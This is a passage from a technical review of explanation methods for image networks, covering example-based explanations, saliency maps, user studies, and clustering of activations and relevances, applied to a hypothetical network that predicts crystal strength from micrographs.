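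Crabbé and colleagues compared SimplEx with averages of the nearest corpus examples, using one network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer and another that classifies handwritten digits. SimplEx reproduced the networks' activation vectors and outputs more accurately and needed only about five examples. The averages improved at first but got worse as they included more distant examples, whereas SimplEx could give irrelevant examples a weight of zero.

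The comparison of activation vectors favours SimplEx by design. SimplEx can reproduce any average of neighbours, and it uses the weights that minimise the error being measured. The experiment usefully shows that a few well-weighted examples can approximate an activation vector, but not that people understand those examples better than the nearest ones.

The weights may also not be unique. If a third example lies halfway between two others, then 75% of the first and 25% of the second gives the same point as half of the first and half of the third. Crabbé and colleagues prove that the weights are unique if no example's vector is redundant in this way. With 2,048 numbers per vector, that condition can hold for at most 2,049 images, so it can't hold for all 5,640 texture pictures.

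A small residual also does not always indicate a meaningful resemblance. Suppose training has made the micrographs' vectors lie almost along a single strength axis. Mixing the vectors of any weak micrograph and any strong one could then closely reproduce the vector of a medium-strength micrograph, regardless of how the crystals in the three images looked.

A large residual is easier to interpret. Crabbé and colleagues trained a network on American cancer patients, mixed 100 American test patients with 100 British ones, and sorted them by residual against an American corpus. The residuals picked out the British patients more reliably than nearest-neighbour distances did. In a similar test with letters mixed in among digits, the neighbour distances did about as well. For the crystals, comparing a micrograph's residual against the textures to its residual against other lots would show how much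 the best combination of textures leaves out.

The choice of corpus can change both the residual and the conclusion a person draws. Crabbé and colleagues describe a British patient whom the network misclassified. The American corpus produced a mixture of very similar patients whom the network had classified correctly, so a doctor using it would have trusted the prediction. In the British corpus, the network had also misclassified the patient with the largest weight, which would have warned the doctor.

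### Attributing the weights to pixels

SimplEx also estimates which pixels of each example make it useful in the mixture. It starts from a baseline image $x_0$, such as an entirely black one, fades it gradually into the example $x_c$, and adds up how much each pixel $i$ moves the activation vector along the way:

$$j_{c,i}=(x_{c,i}-x_{0,i})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x_0+t\,(x_c-x_0)\bigr)\,dt$$

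In this formula, $g$ is the part of the network that turns an image into an activation vector, and $t$ runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the example). The result, the integrated Jacobian, is a whole vector for each pixel. To get a single score, SimplEx keeps only the movement in the direction of the image that needs explaining:

$$p_{c,i}=\frac{(h-h_0)\cdot j_{c,i}}{\lVert h-h_0\rVert^2}$$

where $h_0$ is the baseline's activation vector. A positive score means that the pixel moves the example's vector in the direction of $h$, and a negative score means that it moves it the other way. If the mixture is exact, the scores multiplied by the examples' weights add up to 1.

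To test the scores, Crabbé and colleagues blackened the highest-scoring pixels in a corpus of 500 digits and measured how much the residuals of 100 test images grew. They repeated this with Integrated Gradients, a standard method that scores pixels by their contribution to the network's output rather than to its activation vector. When they blackened only a few pixels, the residuals grew more with the SimplEx scores. With more pixels, the two methods were equivalent.

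The black baseline suits white digits on a black background but would cause problems for crystals. A pixel that is the same in the example and the baseline scores zero, because the first factor in the formula is zero. The black centre of a pit would therefore score zero, however much the network relied on pits. For the patients, Crabbé and colleagues used average values as the baseline. The closest equivalent for micrographs would be an even grey of average brightness.

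### Matching one part to another

Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, match a part of the image directly to a part of a training image. Their algorithm for CNNs runs the image through the network, computes a saliency map for the last grid of activations, and takes the activation vector $a$ at the most salient location. It then retrieves the 50 nearest training images and searches their grids for the location with the most similar vector:

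$$\min_{k,i,j}\ \lVert a-C^{k}_{ij}\rVert\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad M^{k}_{ij}>\frac{\max(M^{k})}{\alpha}$$

Here $C^k_{ij}$ is the activation vector at position $(i,j)$ in neighbour $k$, and $M^k$ is that neighbour's own saliency map. Kenny and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5, so a location qualifies only if its saliency is more than a fifth of the highest value in its image. The viewer sees both images, each with a box around the matched part.

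The constraint prevents matches to parts that the network barely uses. Suppose the image shows a slice of lemon, and one neighbour's saliency peaks at 10. A patch of tablecloth in that neighbour has a distance of 1 and a saliency of 1.5, while a patch of lemon flesh has a distance of 2 and a saliency of 6. The tablecloth is closer, but its saliency is below the threshold of 2, so the algorithm picks the lemon.

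Palmer and colleagues, by contrast, represent each texture photograph by its single most salient location. If that location in a "freckled" photograph is an eye, the freckles on the cheek cannot be matched. The search by Kenny and colleagues would also consider the cheek if it was salient enough. Unlike both methods, SimplEx compares whole images and then divides the credit among their pixels.

For the strength network, searching the training images would match one patch of crystal to another, and the engineer would still have no words for either. Running the constrained search on the texture photographs would keep the words that describe the textures and show where the match is. The boxes would still look more precise than they are, because each activation vector depends on a much wider area than its own cell.

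The search establishes only that the highlighted part and the matched part have similar activations, though Kenny and colleagues describe the matched part as where the network learned the feature. Poché and colleagues distinguish similar examples from influential ones, the training images that most affected the finished network. Showing that a network learned "lemon" from a particular photograph would require estimating how the network would have turned out without that photograph.

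A second version of the algorithm works for networks without a grid of filters. It divides each image into segments of similar pixels, hides everything except one segment, enlarges that segment and passes it through the network to get its vector. With only ten neighbours, this took about 60 seconds per explanation on an ordinary processor, compared with two seconds for the CNN version.

### Which map finds the regions that matter

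The saliency map determines which part of the image to explain and which parts of the neighbours qualify, so Kenny and colleagues compared several kinds. One was class activation mapping (CAM), the weighted sum that Grad-CAM reduces to in a network like ResNet-50. The others were feature activation maps (which two of the researchers proposed in 2019), two segment-based methods, and random maps.

Kenny and colleagues took 500 photographs of birds and 500 from ImageNet, hid either everything outside the most salient region or only that region, and measured the change in the network's score for its original answer. CAM did best overall. One of the segment methods did better at finding a region that could support the answer by itself, especially with small segments. But in the ImageNet photographs, hiding a segment lowered the score less than hiding a random patch did. They suspect that a hole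 in the shape of the object still shows the network its outline.

They also continued training the network with the salient regions hidden in the training images, then measured how much accuracy fell on intact test images. When $\alpha$ was between 3 and 20, the regions CAM found were significantly more important than those chosen at random or by feature activation maps. They advise some caution because the continued training changes the network, a weakness that FastCAM's retraining tests share.

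Hiding all the segments with positive saliency reduced accuracy on birds to 46%, while hiding random segments reduced it to 62%. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, at 66% and 68%, even though the masks covered about two-thirds of each image. Results on micrographs would probably be closer to those on ImageNet, because a micrograph's texture is much the same from edge to edge.

The results favour CAM, which for the strength network amounts to the map of stress contributions described earlier. They don't show how well FastCAM would find the right regions, because the SMOE Scale measures activity alone and none of these maps does.

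### Noticing features and predicting answers

A faithful explanation can still teach people nothing. A common test of what they learn is to ask them to predict what the network will do with a new image. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) showed 64 people with technical backgrounds 14 photographs of cats and horses and asked whether a CNN would recognise the animal in each. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones with the network's results, half successes and half errors. Some participants also saw heatmaps for these 12 examples, but not for the new photograph.

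The heatmaps raised the share of people's predictions about the network that were correct from 55.1% to 60.7% (p = 0.045), which is less than one extra correct answer in 14. People overestimated the network, expecting it to be right in 67% of cases when it was right in 43%. They correctly predicted 79% of its successes, but only 47% of the cases where it detected an animal that wasn't there and 37% of those where it missed one. The heatmaps had no effect on people's confidence.

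The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features they thought the network responded to. Features that a heatmap can highlight, such as ears, legs or an outline, made up 84% of answers from people who saw heatmaps and 55% from those who did not. People who saw heatmaps mentioned background and colour less often.

This shift in attention could mislead people. A heatmap can't highlight brightness or contrast because they are properties of the whole image, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that people may stop considering them. This matters for micrographs because networks trained on molecular solids have predicted lower strength for brighter images.

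Bad explanations can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people studied a classifier's answers for three sets of five images and, after each set, predicted its answers for seven new images. Explanations with no useful information made people's predictions worse than having no explanation. An engineer shown irrelevant textures might therefore be better off with only the predicted stress.

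Example images have done better on a narrower task. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could tell what a single filter in GoogLeNet responds to. Participants saw nine images that activated the filter strongly and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images generated to produce an extreme response.

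Ten people chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Without reference images, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, CNN experts did no better than lay participants. When people saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 73% with a photograph, compared with 64% with a synthetic image.

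These results support Palmer and colleagues' decision to use real pictures and show several at once. They also suggest an easy improvement, which is to show engineers the textures farthest from a micrograph next to the nearest ones. People tended to do better when they also saw images that did not activate the filter, and three participants said these images had been important to their decisions.

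However, 92% is close to a best case, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the filter's response. Micrographs from neighbouring lots would differ much less. The exemplars were also the same kind of picture as the photographs people had to judge, whereas with the textures, people would have to recognise a common property in cloth and crystals. People who know what activates one filter also wouldn't necessarily know how hundreds of filters combine into a predicted stress.

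People may also draw the wrong conclusion from a varied set of example images. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) asked 33 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Simulating the AI let her control how well the example images matched each scene. Some sets matched precisely, while others showed people in the same position relative to the tracks but doing various things, as if the AI had learned that position was what mattered.

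People rated these general sets lower than the precise ones, and about the same as sets that consistently showed the wrong action. Müller had expected them to rate the general sets as highly as the precise ones. People did notice when the position relative to the tracks was wrong. The low ratings are a concern for the textures, because a "dotted" class with cloth, wings and paper works as an explanation only if people look past the differences and see the dots. The problem may be smaller for textures, though, because dots are easier to spot than danger.

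### Recognising wrong answers

Explanations would be most valuable when a network is wrong. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested explanations with 709 people, who judged whether a network's label for a photograph was correct. Some saw only the label and a confidence score. Others also saw up to five training images from the predicted class, either whole or with boxes around five patches that matched patches in the photograph. These matches helped determine the classifier's answer, unlike the boxes of Kenny and colleagues.

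On bird photographs, the best version of the boxes improved overall accuracy by about four percentage points. The table lists results separately for the network's wrong and right labels. The 96% can be calculated from the other two figures in its row because half of the labels in the test were wrong.

| Explanation | Wrong labels that people rejected | Right labels that people accepted | Overall accuracy |
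|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 90% | 65.5% |
| Whole neighbouring images | 33% | 96% | 64.8% |
| Neighbours with matched patches boxed | 53% | 86% | 69.7% |

Seeing whole nearest-neighbour images made people more willing to accept any label. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is because a nearest neighbour looks like the photograph whether the label is right or wrong. The boxes made people more critical of both right and wrong labels. Another group, who saw the same images without the boxes, was less accurate, at 65.7%, so the boxes themselves helped.

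The benefit depends on how often the network is wrong. In ordinary use, these bird classifiers were right about 85% of the time. If people accepted and rejected labels at the rates in the table, they would be right 83% of the time without an explanation, 87% with whole neighbours and 81% with boxes. Someone who accepted every label would be right 85% of the time. The boxes therefore help people find errors, but people who see them would also reject many correct labels.

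On ImageNet, the boxes had no significant effect, and people with no explanation did best, at 81.6%. Most of these objects are familiar, so people could judge the labels for themselves. Each group also saw different images and a different classifier's answers, so comparisons between groups are less certain. *EPIC* (2025) reports a similar weakness in an explanation method that uses typical parts of images. Participants could confirm correct predictions but had trouble identifying incorrect ones.

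The nearest examples may not be the best choice for this purpose. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) asked 98 English speakers to judge a network's classifications of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Each classification came with three training images of the predicted digit. One group saw near neighbours in the network's feature space, and the other saw typical images of the digit. The researchers chose the typical images by computing a median image for each digit and looking for training images close to it in the areas that mattered most to the network's prediction.

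On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the network's errors as 2.83 with near neighbours and 2.49 with typical images. Their ratings of correct readings were almost identical, at 4.35 and 4.33. The typical images seem to have helped because they were less similar to the digit in question. If a badly written 4 looks like a 6, its nearest neighbours among the 6s will be badly written too, so the error is hard to see next to them but obvious next to a typical 6.

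The study had no group without examples, so it doesn't show whether near neighbours were better than no examples. The idea would be easy to try with crystals. An engineer could see typical micrographs of strong lots, as well as the nearest textures, next to a micrograph with a high predicted stress. If the crystals in that micrograph looked nothing like those of the strong lots, the engineer would have reason to check the prediction.

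### Higher ratings for wrong answers

Kenny and colleagues tested their boxes on 163 people. Each person saw 24 photographs that a network had mislabelled and eight that it had labelled correctly, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the label was correct. Every photograph came with a similar training image, and half of the mislabelled ones also had boxes around the matched parts. The researchers split the people into two groups, and each group saw boxes on a different 12 of the mislabelled photographs.

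They first compare the two sets, both with boxes, which had average ratings of 1.93 and 1.77. This comparison can't show the effect of the boxes, because the sets used different photographs and people rated the errors in one set as more correct in general.

The more relevant result came from a split that Kenny and colleagues made after seeing the data. In one set, four of the 12 errors had average ratings above 2, so people evidently found the labels partly acceptable. For these four, the average rating was 2.83 without boxes and 3.04 with them. The p-value was 0.036 in a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.07. A clustering algorithm produced the same two groups each time, but the researchers still chose the comparison afterwards. The evidence for an effect is therefore weak and limited to four photographs.

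If the effect is real, the boxes made people more accepting of wrong answers. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that this may raise ethical concerns, but reply that several labels could plausibly apply to these photographs. In their example, the network labelled a pot pie decorated with lemons as "lemon". The boxes connect the lemon on the pie to a lemon in a training image, so people can see what the network was responding to and reasonably find the label less wrong. On this view, the boxes improved people's sense of how correct the network was.

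The reply is convincing for the pie, because anyone can check that the picture contains lemons. But it doesn't show that people understood the network better. A participant might give a higher rating because they see what the network responded to, or because a pair of matching boxes looks like evidence. To separate these explanations, independent judges could decide before the experiment which labels are defensible. If the boxes improve understanding, they should raise ratings only for those labels. Asking participants to predict the network's answer with the lemons covered would also test their understanding directly.

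Other research gives reasons not to treat favourable ratings as evidence of understanding. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) found that people became significantly worse at predicting a system's answers when noise was added to its estimates of how positive or negative words are, but their ratings of its predictability did not change. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the model was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

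Many evaluations still rely on opinions. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether heatmaps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. Crabbé and colleagues showed ten clinicians a single SimplEx explanation, which described a patient called Joe as 66% Bill and 34% Max, and asked whether they agreed with five statements. Nine agreed that it is important to know which features make two patients similar or different. Only four thought clinicians should be able to choose the patients for comparison, and five disagreed. That choice is one of the main advantages claimed for the method. The survey had no control group and no task, so it shows what these clinicians want from an explanation but not whether SimplEx helps them judge a prediction.

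Misplaced trust is a greater risk with crystals than with the pie, because an engineer can't check a match with "dotted" as easily as a match between two lemons. The earlier proposal to show experts both near and distant textures could follow a study design Elisha and colleagues used for ConEx. They showed 58 people an image with one concept highlighted and five sets of example images, and asked them to choose up to three sets that fitted best, or none. After a test like this, engineers could look at micrographs from lots the network had not trained on and judge whether its predictions were too high or too low. Half would see the nearest textures and half would see textures chosen at random.

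## Clustering and naming the patterns a network detects

The texture study, the concept tests and SimplEx all compare a network's responses with pictures that someone chose beforehand. If the strength network responds to something those pictures don't show, such as poor focus, the texture study will still match the response to one of its 47 textures. Clustering doesn't need pictures chosen for comparison. An algorithm sorts the network's responses into groups, and a person looks at examples from each group and tries to name what they share.

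The result depends on what the algorithm clusters. Clustering heatmaps groups images by where the important regions are, clustering activation vectors groups patches by which filters respond, and clustering relevances groups images by how much each filter contributes to the prediction.

### Grouping heatmaps by location

Clever Hans was a horse, famous around 1900, that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) looked for classifiers that reach right answers in a similar way. They trained a CNN and an older classifier based on Fisher vectors on a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well, but on some horse pictures the CNN's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted a source tag in the lower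 left corner.

About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the benchmark's images came from the photo site Flickr and that the horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the tag, the older classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened significantly, but the CNN's evidence hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

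They made their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is input $i$'s contribution to that unit. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive relevances of 4 and 2. The pixels' relevances still add up to the output.

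Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the group developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to sort them. SpRAy shrinks all the heatmaps for a class to the same size and applies spectral clustering, which groups similar heatmaps together. A large jump in the clustering's eigenvalues indicates how many well-separated groups there are. For the older classifier's horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups, which highlighted the horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, the source tag in upright pictures, and the source tag in wide pictures.

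The researchers had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, so the horse result confirms that SpRAy can find a known fault. The CNN result is a better demonstration, because SpRAy found a fault that the researchers had missed when checking heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. It found a group of aeroplane pictures in which the heatmap highlighted the borders. The researchers had padded the photographs to make them square for the CNN, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the CNN's output.

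Tags and borders are easy to find this way because they appear in regular places. The tag produced two groups, presumably because its position differed between upright and wide pictures. But a crystal pit can be anywhere in a micrograph, so heatmaps of pitted crystals would have little in common. For the strength network, SpRAy would be more useful for finding faults that stay in one place, such as the black margins that Liu and colleagues removed from their images.

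### Grouping activation vectors with k-means

Activation vectors can be used to group similar patches wherever they appear. *Unsupervised Clustering Based Understanding of CNN* (Girish, Singh and Ralescu, 2019) was an early use of unsupervised methods to study the features in different layers. Two papers from March 2026 use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The algorithm starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

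In *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) applied it to a ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They took the training images of one class at a time and clustered the activation vectors from all positions, using five clusters per class for digits and everyday objects and ten for bird species. Each cluster centre is a prototype, and the training patches closest to it show what it stands for. They then assigned each position in a new image to its nearest prototype, which divided the image into coloured segments.

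They also predicted the class from the segments alone, by choosing the class whose prototypes covered the most positions. The table gives the share of test images classified correctly. The last row shows the result of combining activations from three blocks of layers, which gives a more detailed segment map.

| Method | Handwritten digits | Everyday objects | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CNN | 99.4% | 86.1% | 79.1% |
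| Clusters from the last block | 99.4% | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| Clusters from the last three blocks | 98.5% | 77.9% | 52.8% |

Clusters from the last block keep nearly all the information needed to tell the classes apart. Boubekki and Clemmensen describe the drop in accuracy from using earlier blocks as slight, but on birds it is 26 percentage points. The more attractive segment map from earlier blocks is therefore a much poorer account of how the CNN classifies birds.

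To show which segments matter, the method multiplies each position's activations by the class's final weights, as in the contribution map proposed earlier for the strength network, and rescales the results to make classes comparable. It then enlarges this coarse map and averages it within each segment, so every position in a segment gets the same score. This assumes that each segment has one role. If half of a segment raised the class score and the other half lowered it, the average would hide both effects.

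Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does It Look There?*, cluster all the classes together. They first compress the activation vectors with principal component analysis, then use k-means with 32 clusters for handwritten digits (the MNIST collection) and 128 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For each image, they average the Grad-CAM heatmap over the positions in each cluster:

$$P_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{cluster }k} I_j$$

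where $I_j$ is the heatmap's value at position $j$ and $n_k$ is the number of positions in cluster $k$. By repeating this at many points during training, they could compare changes in these averages with changes in the network's confidence. A ResNet-50 learning the digit 7 separated it from 2 and 6 early on, but from 1 and 9 only later, because those digits share more clusters with it.

Some clusters seemed to support sometimes one class and sometimes another. Li and colleagues trained the network a little further without any of the training images that contained one such cluster. The network then confused 2s and 7s an average of 9.8 times over five runs, compared with 14.8 when they used all the images. On CIFAR-10, a cluster showing edges between black and orange areas seemed to make the network confuse cats with dogs. Training without the cat and dog images that contained this cluster,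 then continuing with all the images, reduced these confusions from 261 to 239 and raised accuracy from 81.4% to 84.0%.

The CIFAR-10 improvement is about the size of the variation between runs. Li and colleagues also don't report a comparison with removing the same number of images at random, so part of the benefit could come from changing the balance of the training data. But their experiment tests whether the cluster affects what the network learns, which goes further than just naming it.

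After being retrained with the images in a different order, the digit network used different clusters to separate 2 from 7. It began with a corner on the right of the 7 in the first run and a dot near the top in the second. Clusters therefore describe one trained network. Before drawing conclusions about crystals from clusters in the strength network, an engineer would do well to retrain the network several times and check which clusters return.

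The strength network has no classes, so all the micrographs would be clustered together. Clustering each lot separately would tie the groups to lots, which the network may already distinguish. But if training has put most of the variation along a single strength axis, k-means will mainly divide that axis into intervals. The clusters would then correspond to "weak", "middling" and "strong", and the examples in each might share no visible pattern.

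### Following the relevance of each filter

Clustering filters by their activations can also group filters that have opposite effects on the prediction. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes four filters in VGG-16, an older CNN, that all respond to buttons and keys. A person going by their activations might merge them. But for a photograph of a remote control, two filters for round buttons had positive relevance, and a filter for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed.

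Concept relevance propagation separates the contributions of individual filters to a prediction. It passes relevance back from the chosen output to a layer, sets the relevance of every filter except one to zero, and continues to the pixels. This produces a heatmap for that filter alone, whose values sum to the filter's share of the output. For a photograph of a woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap highlighted mainly the head. The separate heatmaps showed evidence from a red spot and a black eye on the head, dots on the body and stripes on the wings, with the dots contributing most.

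Achtibat and colleagues also choose each filter's example images by relevance rather than activation. Several filters seemed to detect white strokes in general when judged by the images that activated them most. The images in which they were most relevant showed written characters, which the researchers traced to watermarks in several ImageNet classes, including "safe" and "can opener". One of these filters was also relevant to a puma's whiskers and to spider webs, so removing it to stop the network from relying on watermarks could harm legitimate predictions. Switching off the 20 most relevant watermark filters lowered the network's confidence in "safe" for one picture, but the network still recognised it.

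People could use these explanations to find a fault. The researchers trained one network that relied on a black border around the image and one that did not, then asked 25 people per explanation method whether the border had affected a prediction. With concept relevance propagation, people correctly identified 89% of the cases where it had and 73% of those where it had not. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 75% and 53%, and with Integrated Gradients, people's answers were close to guessing. Yet the people who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident. Concept relevance propagation received the lowest ratings for clarity, so ratings were again a poor guide to what people had learned.

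For a strength network with the standard ending, the earlier contribution map divided the predicted stress among locations. Grouping the same sum by filter gives each filter's relevance, which is its final weight times its average output. In the two-activation example from the concept tests, the network encoded surface dots, but its prediction didn't depend on them. The dots' relevance would be zero for every lot, so clustering activations could group lots by their dots, but clustering relevances could not.

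### Prototypes for a whole class

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, cluster filter relevances to summarise the typical ways a network reaches an answer. They compute a vector of filter relevances for every training image in a class and fit a Gaussian mixture to these vectors. This method resembles k-means but also estimates the size and shape of each cluster. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, and people are shown the training image closest to it. One prototype for "flamingo" represents birds standing in water. Comparing a new image with its nearest prototype, filter by filter, might show that the network relied less on red and more on water than usual.

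To compare relevances with activations, Dreyer and colleagues fitted eight prototypes to eight similar animal classes, such as cats, and tested whether new images were matched to the right one. Depending on the network, 56 to 71% were matched correctly using relevances, compared with 25 to 42% using average activations. Part of this lead is built in, because a relevance vector describes the evidence for one class and so already reflects that class's weights. Activations gave more stable prototypes in two of the three networks when the researchers changed the training sample.

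The prototypes exposed many problems in ImageNet. Some represented wrongly labelled pictures, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat" and buses in "passenger car". The typical "carton" prediction relied heavily on a grey Chinese watermark across the whole image. Another group of unusual carton pictures had cats inside, and the network used the cats' features as evidence for "carton".

### How the number of clusters changes the explanation

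Images of cats in cartons were at first only a group of outliers. When Dreyer and colleagues increased the number of prototypes, one of the prototypes represented these images. The number of prototypes can therefore determine whether a pattern appears in the explanation.

An invented example shows how. Suppose a strength network has two filters. Each unit of the first adds 5 psi to the prediction, and each unit of the second subtracts 20 psi. Six patches of crystal have these activations:

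| Patches | Appearance | Activations | Contribution to predicted stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | smooth | (0, 0) | 0 psi |
| B | smooth | (1, 0) | 5 psi |
| C and D | pitted | (4, 0) | 20 psi each |
| E and F | cracked | (4, 2) | −20 psi each |

With two clusters, the best k-means solution puts A and B together and merges the other four. A person would probably name the clusters "smooth" and "rough". The average contribution of "rough" is zero, so an engineer would conclude that roughness doesn't matter. With three clusters, the pitted and cracked patches separate, and in the new explanation pits add 20 psi and cracks subtract 20. With four, A and B also separate, leaving two clusters that both fit the name "smooth".

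Clustering by relevance instead moves the cracked patches to (20, −40) and the pitted ones to (20, 0), because the second filter has a larger weight. Two clusters are now enough to separate the cracked patches from the rest, although the smooth and pitted patches still share a cluster.

SpRAy chooses the number of clusters from the jump in eigenvalues, and the two k-means papers fix it in advance. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) groups activations into five clusters and names them from a fixed set of concepts. Adding more clusters produced almost the same names, like the two "smooth" clusters, with lower scores on average. Dreyer and colleagues found that using more prototypes made it easier to place new images and detect outliers but made the prototypes less stable. For the crystals, one could report the explanation for several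 numbers of clusters and trust a pattern more if it appears in most of them.

### Names from a guessing game

A cluster begins as a set of unlabeled example patches. Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Network Visualizations*, collected names through an online game. In each layer of a VGG-16 network, they grouped the filters that responded to the same area of an image, using a standard measure of separation to choose the number of groups, from three to eight. Fifty photographs from ten classes gave 1,954 highlighted areas.

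The 210 players, mostly computer engineering students, saw only a highlighted area and had to guess the class of the hidden photograph. They could reveal more of it up to five times, but lost points for doing so. After guessing, they typed in the features that had helped them. A language-processing program merged similar words, and each word's score depended on how often players used it, how many hints they needed and whether they guessed correctly.

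Hiding the rest of the picture stops players from naming something outside the highlighted area, such as a football pitch when only grass is highlighted. But the guessing introduces its own bias. In a church picture, one highlighted area was mostly sky, yet the leading labels included "steeple" and "cross" because those features revealed the answer. The program also failed to merge "cross" with "crucifix". Some players had trouble naming features they didn't know, which would be a greater problem with pictures of crystals than with pictures of churches.

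Bianchi and colleagues used TCAV, which tests whether a concept direction raises a class score, to check the five main labels for the tench, a fish. All five had high, statistically significant scores. One was "person", which suggests that the network had partly learned to recognise the people in the photographs. The check shows that the network is sensitive to the named concept, but not that the cluster with that name is what detects it, so a mislabelled cluster could still pass if its label mattered elsewhere in the network.

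In a survey of 165 people, the named maps scored 5.8 out of 7 for informativeness, compared with 5.0 for Grad-CAM. The two did not differ significantly in understandability, usefulness, trust or satisfaction.

### Names from a language model

Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025), in *LLEXICORP*, replaced the players with GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images. Concept relevance propagation finds the five filters most relevant to a prediction and supplies example images with heatmaps for each. GPT-4o describes the pattern the examples share. In a separate step, it receives the original image, the filter's heatmap and the predicted class, and explains how the pattern relates to the prediction. It then summarises the five explanations. GPT-4o names single filters here, but the same procedure would work for a cluster's examples.

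Twenty-one volunteers rated the results for eight ImageNet photographs. The table gives the share who agreed with each statement, for the most relevant filter and for the other four.

| Statement | Most relevant filter | Other four filters |
|---|---|---|
| The name fits the pattern in the example images | 94% | 70 to 77% |
| The description identifies the highlighted area in the original image | 85% | 52 to 58% |
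| The explanation is useful for understanding the prediction | 92% | 56 to 58% |

The names were better than the explanations of where the pattern appeared. In one picture, predicted as "cheeseburger", the heatmap highlighted French fries, but GPT-4o had named the filter "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel". Its explanation was that fries have a similar shape and often accompany cheeseburgers. This could be right, but the instructions allow GPT-4o to connect a pattern to an image through shared visual features or through things that often occur together, and it already has the predicted class. It can therefore produce a plausible explanation for many wrong names.

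The volunteers judged whether the text sounded reasonable, but nobody tested it against the network. Covering the fries, or replacing them with wooden sticks, would show whether the filter and the prediction respond as the explanation implies. A newer language model might describe the examples more accurately, but these tests would still be necessary because several names can fit the same examples equally well.

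### Discovered concepts and fixed vocabularies

Clustering can reveal patterns that nobody would have listed in advance. Dreyer and colleagues found that a network relied on blur to recognise Windsor ties, because many of the training pictures had low resolution. A reference set of tie parts would not have included blur. If the 47 textures were used to name filters, one that detects poor focus might be labelled "smeared", and an engineer would look for a physical cause in the crystals instead of checking the microscope.

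Many discovered patterns have no clear name. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues tried to make discovered concepts easier to recognise while still accounting for the whole prediction. Their method cuts images into segments with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on outlines drawn by people, and runs each segment through the CNN while limiting the influence of its surroundings. A clustering algorithm then groups segments with similar activations, using the average number of segments per image as the number of clusters. Each cluster defines a small set of directions in activation space.

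An image's activation vector $h$ is then a sum of one part $h_i$ for each concept and a remainder. If the last step of the network is linear, with weights $w$, the same division applies to the output:

$$w\cdot h=\sum_i w\cdot h_i+w\cdot h_{\text{rest}}$$

If the concepts accounted for 300 of the 400 psi that a micrograph's activations add to the predicted stress, we could see that 100 psi was unexplained. The texture ranking doesn't show how much it leaves unexplained. But the sum would be just as exact if the concepts were meaningless, so it measures how much they account for, not whether their names are right.

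Grobrügge and colleagues therefore tested the concepts on 41 people. Each person saw an image with one segment highlighted and had to match it to one of five groups of examples. They matched the new method's concepts correctly 70% of the time, compared with 43% for ACE and 31% for MCD, two earlier discovery methods. They also agreed more on what to call each concept. But they found only 67% of the new method's concepts recognisable, which leaves a third without a usable name. Hiding the new method's concepts in order of their calculated importance also reduced the network's accuracy faster than doing the same with concepts from either earlier method.

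This clarity comes partly from limits on what the method can discover, since its segments follow outlines that people tend to draw. The method also ignores segments that cover less than 1% of the image. In the strength network's input, that is a square about 24 micrometres wide, so a pit 3 micrometres across could not be its own segment. The method would probably outline whole crystals and group pitted ones together only if the pits dominated their activations.

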